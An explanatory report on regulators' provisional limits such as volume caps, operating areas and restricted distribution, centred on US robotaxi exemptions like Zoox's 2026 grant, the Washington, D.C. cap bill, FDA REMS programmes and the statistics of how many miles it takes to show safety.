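# Volume caps, operating areas and restricted distribution as limits on provisional deployment

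## Why regulators limit a deployment instead of approving or refusing it

Provisional deployment is the real-world use of a product, under conditions that can change, before there is enough evidence to allow unrestricted use. The regulator allows the product to be used but limits the number of units, where and under what conditions they operate, or who may use them. US authorities set such limits for vehicles that do not meet every federal safety standard, driverless taxis, drones and certain high-risk drugs. Some AI developers voluntarily do something similar, using access tiers to control which users get which model or capability.

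### Harms that appear only in use

Testing before release cannot reveal every risk, as drug trials show. According to Berlin, Glasser and Ellenberg, most drugs go on sale after fairly short studies in about 500 to 3,000 people, which is enough to detect common side effects but not to reliably detect rare or delayed ones. If a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there would be 0.3 cases on average in a trial of 3,000 people, and about three in four such trials would have none. If a million people took the drug, about 100 would die from this side effect.

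Surprises after approval are common. *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a study in the medical journal JAMA of more than 200 medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. Nearly a third later had a safety event. That count includes new warnings and safety notices, so it measures how often knowledge about a drug changed after approval, which is a much lower bar than finding the drug unacceptable.

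If a regulator releases a product without limits and relies on monitoring, people may be harmed before the monitoring reveals a problem. The FDA monitors every approved drug. *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* describes its database of adverse-event reports, which manufacturers must file and doctors and the public may file. Within four months of the approval of the antibiotic linezolid in 2000, the FDA had four reports of a serious bone-marrow condition, and the label changed. The painkiller bromfenac, sold as Duract, left the market in 1998, only months after approval, following reports of severe liver injuries, many of them fatal. Those reports came after patients had already been injured, and no cap limited how many people took the drug in the meantime.

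Products also become harder to withdraw as they spread. David Collingridge called this the control dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its social effects, but by the time the effects are clear, society has come to depend on it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) contrasts two responses to this dilemma. One is to predict the effects better, which helps but leaves room for surprises. The other is to introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and adjust.

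Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for doing this responsibly, and several could serve as instructions for a deployment limit: monitoring the risks, containing them as far as is reasonable, scaling up deliberately, staying willing to stop, avoiding lock-in, and reversing any harm or compensating for it. The first condition is that developers should have exhausted the other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests, so a limit does not replace thorough testing.

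### Exposure and expected harm

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, in a stated unit such as vehicle miles, flights, patients or requests. It enters a simple relation:

expected harm = harm rate per unit of exposure × units of exposure × severity of each harm

For road traffic, Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, expresses the expected number of injured people as the product of exposure, accidents per unit of exposure, and injured people per accident. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, a page from a European knowledge base on driverless vehicles, lists the same three factors.

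A hypothetical example shows which factor each limit affects. Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 driverless shuttles, each covering 50,000 miles a year. The shuttles have two injury collisions per million miles, and each injures 1.5 people on average. The regulator first caps the fleet at 100 shuttles, then restricts them to slow roads in dry weather, then requires a trained attendant on board.

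| Limits in force | Million miles a year | Injury collisions per million miles | People injured per collision | Expected injured a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Cap of 100 shuttles | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Cap, slow dry roads | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Cap, slow dry roads, trained attendants | 5 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The cap reduces only exposure. A passenger runs the same risk per mile in the small fleet as in the large one, but fewer people are injured if the company has underestimated that risk. If the true rate is 20 collisions per million miles and not two, the full fleet injures 1,500 people a year, which is 1,350 more than the company expected. The capped fleet injures 150, which is 135 more than expected.

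A cap on vehicles only indirectly caps miles, though. If the company runs each of its 100 shuttles for twice as many hours, exposure doubles but the company stays within its limit. A mileage total also treats a mile on an empty road the same as a mile past a school at closing time. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV (2002) concluded that exposure and risk have general definitions, but that road-safety work has to define both afresh for the issue at hand. Regulators should likewise set each limit in a unit that tracks the harm it is meant to reduce.

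Operating conditions affect both the rate and the severity, and there is good evidence of this for speed. In Nilsson's model, the number of injury accidents changes with the square of average speed and the number of fatal accidents with its fourth power. Sweden provided a test of the model in 1979, when it lowered the limit on some roads from 110 to 90 km/h to save energy. Average speed fell from 105 to 94 km/h. For that change, the model predicts 20 percent fewer injury accidents and 36 percent fewer fatal ones, and the actual falls were 25 and 52 percent. The confidence interval for the fall in fatal accidents runs from 10 to 90 percent, so it is much more certain that they fell than by how much.

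User restrictions mainly lower the rate, since trained people make fewer mistakes and choose more suitable cases. This sorting is a simplification, because a boundary on the service area will usually reduce miles driven as well as difficulty, and a doctor who monitors patients may catch an injury while it is still mild.

Pedestrians near the 100 shuttles bear the remaining risk, without having been asked, so that others can ride safely later. Van de Poel thinks individual consent cannot work here, partly because it would give each affected person a veto. The framework instead calls for approval by a democratically legitimate body and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits.

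### The regulators and the questions they must settle

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which vehicles must meet to be sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve ordinary models in advance, but it can exempt a nonstandard one from the standards. State vehicle regulators license drivers and register vehicles, and in some states they also issue permits for driverless operation. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles permits driverless vehicles on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission permits them to carry paying passengers.

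The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and pilots and manages the national airspace, so it can regulate where drones fly, how high and over whom. The FDA reviews drugs before sale. If a label alone is not enough to keep a drug's benefits above its risks, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may restrict who prescribes, dispenses or receives the drug.

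Whatever the product, a limit has to answer six questions.

1. How many? A volume cap may apply to units made, units in use at once, or people served. On most grounds for exemption NHTSA's cap is 2,500 vehicles a year.
2. Where, and under what conditions? The answer may be a geofence, which is a geographic boundary on operation, or a ceiling on speed, or a rule about weather or time of day.
3. By whom? Restricted distribution means supply only through certified prescribers, pharmacies, operators or users.
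4. For how long? NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* gives manufacturers two or three years to build exempted vehicles, depending on the ground for the exemption.
5. With what reporting? Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section, a new REMS needs an assessment by 18 months, another by three years and another in the seventh year.
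6. What ends it? NHTSA may terminate an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that rested on false information, and any interested person may petition for termination.

A scheme that doesn't require reporting produces no evidence for widening its limits. Without an end condition, a scheme can become permanent because nobody reviews it.

### Provisional limits and permanent conditions

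Regulators set a provisional limit because evidence is missing, and they expect to relax, tighten or drop it as evidence comes in. A permanent condition of safe use deals with a known danger that further experience will not remove. FDA's *What's in a REMS?* gives the example of a drug that can cause birth defects. Patient and prescriber may have to sign an agreement so that both understand the need for a negative pregnancy test before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. More data will not make that drug safe in pregnancy. The cap of 100 shuttles is provisional, because several million miles with few injuries would be a reason to raise it. The quickest test is whether anyone can name evidence that would lift the limit; if not, the limit is permanent, even if it is called provisional.

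The U.S. Code's *General exemptions* section lets the Secretary of Transportation exempt vehicles "on a temporary basis", but only the permission to manufacture is temporary. According to NHTSA, a vehicle built under the exemption stays subject to its terms for life. NHTSA's interim guidance adds some flexibility through operational authorizations. These documents set operating conditions, and the agency can update them without granting a new exemption. A manufacturer could start in one city and later ask for more places or new vehicle capabilities.

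Restrictions in drug programmes can change, although they look permanent because they mostly address known, serious risks. The manufacturer may propose changes at any time, and the FDA may demand them or remove a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) that it judges no longer necessary, as Healio (2017) notes. The FDA can also impose a REMS on a drug already on sale if new safety information justifies it.

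When officials mistake a provisional limit for a permanent condition, nobody gathers the evidence that would justify widening it. The opposite mistake makes years without injuries look like a reason to drop a permanent condition, when that condition may be what prevented the injuries.

### Delay, and access that would not otherwise exist

The main objection to limits is that they delay benefits. Benefits grow with exposure just as harms do, so the shuttle cap cuts both rides and injuries by nine-tenths. If the shuttles are safer than the cars they would replace, the cap leaves people in more dangerous vehicles.

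*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) describes a window in which a treatment can still help each patient, which closes with death or irreversible damage. As long as the number of new cases stays steady, every year of delay means that one yearly cohort of patients misses its window, whether the disease progresses slowly or quickly. Restrictions after approval can also delay treatment. Healio reports concerns that REMS requirements add to busy clinicians' workload and may lengthen the wait for needed medicines. In the U.S. Code, Congress requires that restrictions not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", particularly for patients who have life-threatening conditions, functional limitations or trouble reaching care, such as those in rural areas.

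The main argument for a limit is that it permits use that the regulator would otherwise refuse. By law, the FDA may impose such limits on a drug only if it determines that without them the drug could not be approved or would lose its existing approval. FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* makes the same point to health care providers about REMS in general. For vehicles, this is nearly a matter of law, because a manufacturer cannot sell a noncompliant model without an exemption.

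For drugs, it is harder to check whether a restriction replaced a refusal or an unrestricted approval, because outsiders cannot observe what the FDA would have decided without the option to restrict. An agency with a middle option may use it on products that it would have refused, which adds access, and also on products that it would have approved without restrictions, which reduces access. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook for regulatory professionals, notes that adjusting a REMS is easier than withdrawing a product and that this suits both the manufacturer and the FDA. Because of this convenience, the FDA is likely to use restrictions in both ways.

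Some critics worry instead that limited release lets products in too early. Eichler and colleagues defend adaptive licensing, in which a regulator first licenses a drug for a limited population, then widens or narrows the licence as study results come in. They insist that expected benefits must outweigh expected risks for that first population, as under ordinary approval, but the regulator demands less certainty about those estimates before the first patient gets the drug. They acknowledge that some organisations that assess treatments for health systems see this as abandoning tried and tested routes to market. Those organisations have a point when the promised later studies do not arrive, because the early licence is then an approval on less evidence.

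## How the US caps vehicles exempt from safety standards

Many US vehicle safety standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. They require a brake pedal, for instance, which is useless in a vehicle that nobody will drive by hand. A company that wants to build such a vehicle can apply to NHTSA for a Part 555 exemption, named after the part of the federal regulations that sets out the procedure.

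### Four grounds for an exemption

The company has to qualify on at least one of four grounds. NHTSA asks for different proof on each.

| Ground | What the company must show | Limit on numbers | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial economic hardship | It tried in good faith to comply, and complying or being refused would cause the hardship | Open only to companies that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year | 3 years |
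| Low-emission vehicle | The vehicle has low emissions, and the exemption would not unreasonably reduce its safety | 2,500 a year | 2 years |
| New safety feature | The feature is innovative and at least as safe as the standard it departs from | 2,500 a year | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | The vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that meets the standards | 2,500 a year | 2 years |

A hardship application consists mostly of financial information. The company itemises the cost of modifying each part immediately and at the end of each year of the exemption, estimates the effect on the vehicle's price, and submits three years of accounts. The 10,000 figure is an eligibility threshold for companies applying on this ground, not a cap on the number of exempted vehicles.

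On the equal-safety ground, NHTSA compares whole vehicles, so a company can argue that a strength in one area makes up for a missing feature in another. To grant an exemption on any of the four grounds, NHTSA must also find that it is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the vehicle safety law.

The cap is 2,500 vehicles for both a low-emission car with an ordinary driver and a robotaxi with no manual controls. It doesn't vary with how dangerous the vehicle is, how many miles it will cover or how strong the evidence is. NHTSA can adjust for these factors only through the conditions it attaches to each exemption.

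NHTSA announces each application in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and posts the documents in a public docket, except for material the company has asked it to keep confidential. It then takes comments, decides, and publishes its reasons. A rejected company may reapply with new information or arguments. If NHTSA grants an exemption with an operational authorization, it issues both together so the company can start work at once.

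Renewal follows the same steps as a first application, with one difference. If the company files a complete renewal application at least 60 days before its exemption expires, the exemption stays in force until NHTSA decides, so the company can keep building vehicles under it even if the decision comes after the expiry date.

### How the fleet grows under a fixed cap

The cap applies to the number of vehicles built in 12 months and does not directly limit how many are on the road. A company that builds up to the limit can have 2,500 vehicles after one year, 5,000 after two and, with one renewal, 10,000 after four, if none has been scrapped.

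The fleet stops growing only when the company retires vehicles as fast as it builds them:

largest fleet = vehicles allowed per year × years each vehicle stays in service

At 2,500 vehicles a year and a service life of five years, the fleet would reach 12,500 vehicles. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, like the shuttles in the earlier example, the fleet would cover 125 million miles a year after the first year's production and 625 million at full size, a fivefold increase in exposure under the same annual cap.

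Vehicles built under an exemption can stay on the road after it ends, since only the permission to build them is temporary. The 2,500-vehicle limit applies to each manufacturer, so the national total depends on how many companies hold exemptions.

A rule change in July 2026 lets vehicles built before an exemption is granted qualify for a commercial exemption, as Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains, so a company can begin production while its application is pending. The company may then have a stock of vehicles ready on the day of approval, which would shorten the slow early period when the fleet is small and a regulator might hope to see problems.

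A regulator that wants to hold exposure steady would do better to cap the number of vehicles in use at one time, or the miles they drive. NHTSA could try to do this through the terms of a Part 555 exemption, since the law lets it set whatever terms it considers appropriate.

### The Zoox exemption of July 2026

Amazon-owned Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals and two rows of seats that face each other. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 on the equal-safety ground for a two-year exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA requested more information about the vehicle, its driving software and its operation. In March 2026 it opened a 30-day comment period, and the docket received 120 comments.

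NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, a little over eleven months after Zoox applied. It covers parts of eight standards:

- No. 103, windshield defrosting and defogging
- No. 104, windshield wiping and washing
- No. 108, lamps and reflective devices
- No. 111, rear visibility
- No. 135, light vehicle brake systems
- No. 201, occupant protection in interior impact
- No. 205, glazing materials
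- No. 208, occupant crash protection

Most of these help a driver to see, to be seen or to stop. Two cover occupant protection, which passengers need whoever is driving. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes planned changes to those two standards, which concern sun visors and warning labels. This suggests that Zoox may have needed relief from details of that kind, and not from the core crash requirements.

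NHTSA concluded that the standards would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. It also attached conditions to the exemption, and The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports several of them. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, keep all its remote operators in the United States, and publish maps of where the vehicles run. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge fares.

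The ban on sales keeps the vehicles under Zoox's control, so one company can update, ground or recall the whole fleet. If Zoox sold them, NHTSA would have to reach thousands of owners to enforce a new condition.

NHTSA's announcement allows Zoox 2,500 vehicles annually for two years, which Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* correctly totals as 5,000. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) instead gives 2,500 over the two years.

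Either figure is far above the size of Zoox's fleet. In July 2026 the company recalled its driving software because it might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA (2026) counted 105 affected vehicles, which The Straits Times describes as the whole fleet. The first year's allowance is about 24 times as large, so production and state permits initially limit Zoox more than the cap does. The cap could become a constraint later, since Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year.

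### The argument about missing data

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told Funk and O'Neil that "there really was no data behind the promises". By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the application's extensive information and data on the vehicle's design in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*.

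Both could be right, because design data and driving data cover different things. Engineers can measure whether a camera shows as much as a mirror, or whether a vehicle without a brake pedal stops within the required distance. Those measurements would not show how the software behaves when a firefighter waves traffic away from a burning building. No federal standard for driving software exists yet, though Morrison expects the first by the end of the Trump administration.

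Morrison's public comments draw a similar distinction. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent performance requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would operate appropriately. This is a reasonable case for reporting duties and adjustable conditions, but it does not provide the evidence Kurdock wanted before deployment. Morrison spoke more generally to Funk and O'Neil, pointing to NHTSA's investigations and recalls and saying that Americans should not be terribly worried.

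The dispute is harder to judge from outside because the public docket contains only redacted versions of Zoox's application, its appendices and its answers to NHTSA's questions. The agency may have seen driving data that commenters could not. If so, it could have answered much of the objection by publishing summary figures, such as miles driven without a human on board and the number of collisions.

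Data after deployment are incomplete too. According to Funk and O'Neil, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, complains that most robotaxi companies do not report how many miles they drive. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate, and more reported crashes might only mean a larger fleet.

Other commenters disagreed about whether NHTSA should grant the exemption at all. According to Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026), cyclists, disability rights groups and some road safety organisations supported Zoox, while transport unions opposed it. The Transportation Trades Department, which represents AFL-CIO transport unions, asked NHTSA to reject the petition or attach strict conditions. It wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its vehicles at all times and to get NHTSA's approval before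 making any change to the circumstances in which they may drive.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally favours deregulation, worried instead that if NHTSA bases general standards on what it learns from Zoox, competitors with other designs may find them harder to meet. Zoox is the first robotaxi company with a commercial exemption, and NHTSA plans oversight that evolves with Zoox's technology. Exemptions for several designs would reduce the risk to competitors, and NHTSA is already reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed driverless vehicle.

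Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-car company, sought an exemption for a shuttle called the Origin but never received one (Levin, *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*).

### Robotaxis that the cap does not cover

Part 555 covers vehicles that do not meet a federal safety standard. A company that installs driving software in a car that already meets every standard needs no exemption and has no federal cap. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, uses modified Jaguar I-Pace cars, and Tesla's robotaxi service uses its Model Y. Levin contrasts both with Zoox's purpose-built vehicles.

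Most robotaxi driving therefore takes place outside the cap. Waymo had analysed more than 271 million driverless miles by late 2026, according to Ibrahim in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. A Zoox fleet of 2,500 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need more than two years to cover that distance.

The risks that have worried the public apply to vehicles with and without steering wheels. Robotaxis have driven around stopped school buses, entered construction zones and frozen at busy intersections. A steering wheel doesn't prevent any of this when the software is driving and the driver's seat is empty, though it may help afterwards, for example if a police officer needs to move a stalled car. A cap on vehicles without steering wheels is therefore a poorly targeted way to limit the risk from untested driving software.

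Whether the cap applies also depends on who decides that a vehicle breaks a standard. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company can declare that an unusual design complies and start building. Zoox did this in 2022. NHTSA called Zoox an outlier for self-certifying instead of seeking an available exemption, ordered it to explain the basis for the certification, and opened an investigation in March 2023. In 2025 NHTSA allowed Zoox to run vehicles for demonstration, without charging fares.

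Tesla also self-certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Tesla did not petition for an exemption. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification of up to 1,000 vehicles. Stan notes that self-certification is the normal route under US law. The question is whether a vehicle that lacks controls the standards specify can use it.

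If Tesla's certification holds, the company can build as many Cybercabs as it likes. If NHTSA finds that the vehicle does not comply, Tesla would need an exemption to deploy it commercially, and an exemption on the ground Zoox used would limit it to 2,500 a year. A company with an unusual design therefore has a reason to certify it as compliant and defend that decision later, particularly if it plans to build in large numbers. NHTSA could reduce that incentive by deciding disputed cases before production begins.

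NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. It has proposed changes to the rules on brakes, transmission shifting and windshield clearing, and it plans more on mirrors, lights and controls. Once this work is complete, NHTSA says, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary. A vehicle like Zoox's could then comply with the standards, and the cap would no longer apply to it, even if Congress hadn't voted to raise the cap. This would be sensible where a requirement only ever served a human driver. But NHTSA might then need another legal basis to impose on new vehicles the conditions it attaches to exemptions, such as maps and reports of inappropriate stops.

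### The proposal to raise the cap to 90,000

Only Congress can change the 2,500-vehicle cap. A proposal to raise it to 90,000 vehicles a year appeared alongside the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), a broader bill on driverless vehicles. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that the 90,000 figure comes from a separate draft by Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that this draft would extend exemptions to five years. The article is a weak source, since it gives the current exemption period as one year when NHTSA gives two or three.

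The text of the SELF DRIVE Act offers some support for this account. The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) lists sections on safety requirements for automated vehicles, testing, equipment that companies may make inoperative, and the security of connected vehicles. None of the headings mentions exemptions or a cap. One of those sections could still change the cap, but the proposal is more likely to be in the separate draft.

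The SELF DRIVE Act could make the cap less important. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would let manufacturers build vehicles without manual controls. They would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. States would lose much of their power to regulate these vehicles. A company that could lawfully build a vehicle under these rules would have little reason to seek an exemption, whether the cap was 2,500 vehicles or 90,000.

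Neither change had become law by the summer of 2026. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records that a subcommittee sent H.R. 7390 to the full committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-written the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). In June, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the bill. The committee had approved a wider vehicle bill, H.R. 7389, but without major provisions on automated vehicles, so it presumably left out the 36-fold increase in the exemption cap. When NHTSA approved Zoox's exemption at the end of July, the cap was still 2,500 vehicles a year.

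Industry groups want faster deployment. At a hearing in January, Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued for national standards that support the safe and immediate deployment of automated vehicles. An industry group whose members include Waymo pressed for the SELF DRIVE Act despite resistance from unions.

Safety groups and truckers focused on who would check the evidence. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not have to routinely submit their safety cases to NHTSA. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, said in a letter that the bill would let 80,000-pound trucks operate on "unverified assertions" by companies with a financial interest in deploying them (quoted in Land Line's *Expanding autonomous company wants to skip eight safety rules*, 2026).

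These objections are to the SELF DRIVE Act generally, but they are relevant to its cap of 90,000. With a cap of 2,500, a mistaken safety finding affects a few thousand vehicles before the next renewal. With 90,000 a year and a five-year period, one company could build 450,000 vehicles on a single finding. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, the first year's production alone would cover 4.5 billion miles a year and would pass Waymo's 271 million in about three weeks.

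There are two fair arguments for raising the cap somewhat. The present cap limits purpose-built vehicles but not converted cars, although the safety of their software may be equally uncertain. A factory designed for 10,000 vehicles a year is also expensive to run at a quarter of its capacity. These arguments support a cap that rises in steps as a company reports miles and injuries. They do not seem to justify an immediate increase to 90,000 for companies that have not yet put 2,500 vehicles on the road.

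### The cap that Washington, D.C. rejected

A city can choose a different kind of cap, as a bill in Washington, D.C., shows. District law allows companies to test automated vehicles only with a human safety driver on board. In May 2026, D.C. Council member Charles Allen introduced a bill to permit commercial driverless service. The first version limited each operator to 200 vehicles until 1 January 2028, according to WTOP's *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026).

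The bill also required 250,000 miles of testing, $5 million of insurance, $6 million in fees for a three-year permit, and a tax of 15 cents per mile, according to Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026). It would also ban paid rides until 2028, according to Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026). Before the committee vote, Allen rewrote the bill to cap all companies combined at 800 vehicles, while keeping the limit of 200 per company.

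Unlike the federal cap, this one would have applied to vehicles in the city regardless of who built them or whether they met federal standards, so Waymo's Jaguars would have counted. A company with 200 vehicles would have had to retire one before adding another, so its total could not have grown with each year's production.

The purpose of the cap is less clear. Allen said that safety, especially for pedestrians, was the guiding principle for allowing these vehicles. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that he also wanted to prevent congestion, raise revenue and avoid repeating the unregulated arrival of Uber and Lyft. Ibrahim lists the cap among the concessions to council members who feared for drivers' jobs.

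These aims call for different limits. If the aim is safety, the cap should rise once the vehicles have driven enough miles with few injuries. In the first version, the 200-vehicle limit would have ended on a fixed date regardless of the safety record. At the July hearing, the D.C. Chamber of Commerce asked the council to drop both the cap and the city's permanent power to impose new ones, and to let fleets grow as they reached safety milestones. Milestones would have tied the limit to evidence, but without the power to impose a new cap, the city would have had one fewer way to respond if the safety record worsened.

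To limit congestion, the total cap of 800 vehicles makes more sense than the cap of 200 per company, because traffic depends on how many vehicles are on the street, not who owns them. But 800 vehicles circling empty at rush hour cause more congestion than 800 carrying passengers at midnight. The mileage tax, which was meant to discourage empty driving, addressed this more directly than a cap.

The cap would have protected jobs well at first. The District has a gig workforce of about 35,000, according to Mondaq. If each robotaxi displaced the work of three part-time drivers, 800 robotaxis would affect 2,400 people, or about 7 percent of that workforce. But no safety record would justify lifting a cap meant to protect jobs. By the test in the previous section, the cap would therefore be a permanent condition, and the council would have to defend it as labour policy.

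The committee rejected the bill in November 2026 on a 3–3 vote. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George voted against it and said the technology was still in a test phase and "D.C. cannot be a guinea pig", according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Opponents also mentioned motorcades, protests and labour rights. Zachary Parker, who also voted no, said he supported bringing automated vehicles to the District but was concerned about existing jobs and about who would benefit from new ones.

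Supporters had evidence that the vehicles were safe, though none from driverless operation in Washington. Ibrahim cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's vehicles had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This is stronger evidence than Waymo's own analysis, which found even larger reductions for serious crashes. But a lower crash rate does not address Parker's concern, since safer robotaxis would, if anything, attract more passengers and take more work from drivers.

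A small cap is meant to win cautious approval for a deployment that would otherwise be rejected. In the District it did not persuade enough members, partly because their objections went beyond safety and partly because Lewis George objected to the experiment itself, which a cap of any size would still allow. Waymo's cars there therefore remain in the testing phase, with a human behind the wheel.

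## Working out what a capped deployment can show and how much harm it can do

A cap on vehicles also limits how many miles of evidence a deployment can produce and how many people it can hurt in the meantime. A regulator can estimate both with short calculations, whether the cap is the 800 vehicles that Washington considered or the federal limit of 2,500 a year.

### The rule of three

Suppose people have used a product n times and nobody has come to harm. If each use carries a probability p of harm, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The next step is to find the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

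(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record of length n would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, and call this shortcut the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound.

If 3,000 trial patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the upper bound on the risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients with no cases.

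The rule assumes that every use carries the same risk, that one harm does not make another more likely, and that someone records every harm.

### Miles needed to check the death rate

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher.

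That distance depends on the benchmark. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, which gives 294 million. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the nonprofit National Safety Council, separately estimates the rate for the same six months at 1.12, which gives 267 million. In 2021, when the rate was 1.38, a fleet would have needed only 217 million. A regulator should therefore choose the benchmark before the deployment starts. Otherwise, a company might pass only because human drivers had a bad year.

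A death does not end the test, but it makes the test longer. With exact limits for small counts, the distances at the 2025 rate are:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, it needs 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving the difference, and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. If the fleet is only 5 percent safer, it needs 215 billion. They note that a regulator could require fewer miles if it asked only for evidence that the vehicles are at most slightly worse than human drivers.

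*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a test for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters for early deployments but less for the 5-billion-mile figure, because a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance and Kalra and Paddock use the bell curve only above 30.

### Deaths under a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year

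Suppose a company builds 2,500 vehicles a year at an even pace for two years, and each drives 50,000 miles a year. The fleet grows from nothing to 5,000, so on average 2,500 vehicles are on the road:

2,500 vehicles × 50,000 miles × 2 years = 250 million miles

At the human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million, that distance would bring 2.75 deaths on average, and a fleet twice as deadly would cause 5.5. But counts this small vary a lot by chance. The deadlier fleet would have three deaths or fewer about one time in five, and could then look as safe as human drivers, while a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have five or more about one time in seven.

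Two years under the cap would therefore provide little evidence about the death rate, but the cap would limit how many people a mistake could kill. If the fleet were twice as deadly as human drivers, about three more people would die than if people had driven the same miles. Under the proposed cap of 90,000 a year, there would be about 99 extra deaths.

A much smaller fleet provides almost no evidence about deaths. The 105 vehicles in Zoox's July 2026 recall would cover 5.25 million miles a year at the assumed mileage, so they would need about 52 years to reach 275 million. After one year without a death, the upper bound would be 57 deaths per 100 million miles, or 52 times the human rate. Nobody expects a rate that high, but the evidence to rule it out has to come from testing and from less serious crashes.

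### What injuries and minor crashes can show sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about them sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 3.9 million miles without an injury could show that its rate was no higher. To have an 80 percent chance of showing a 20 percent improvement, it would need 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

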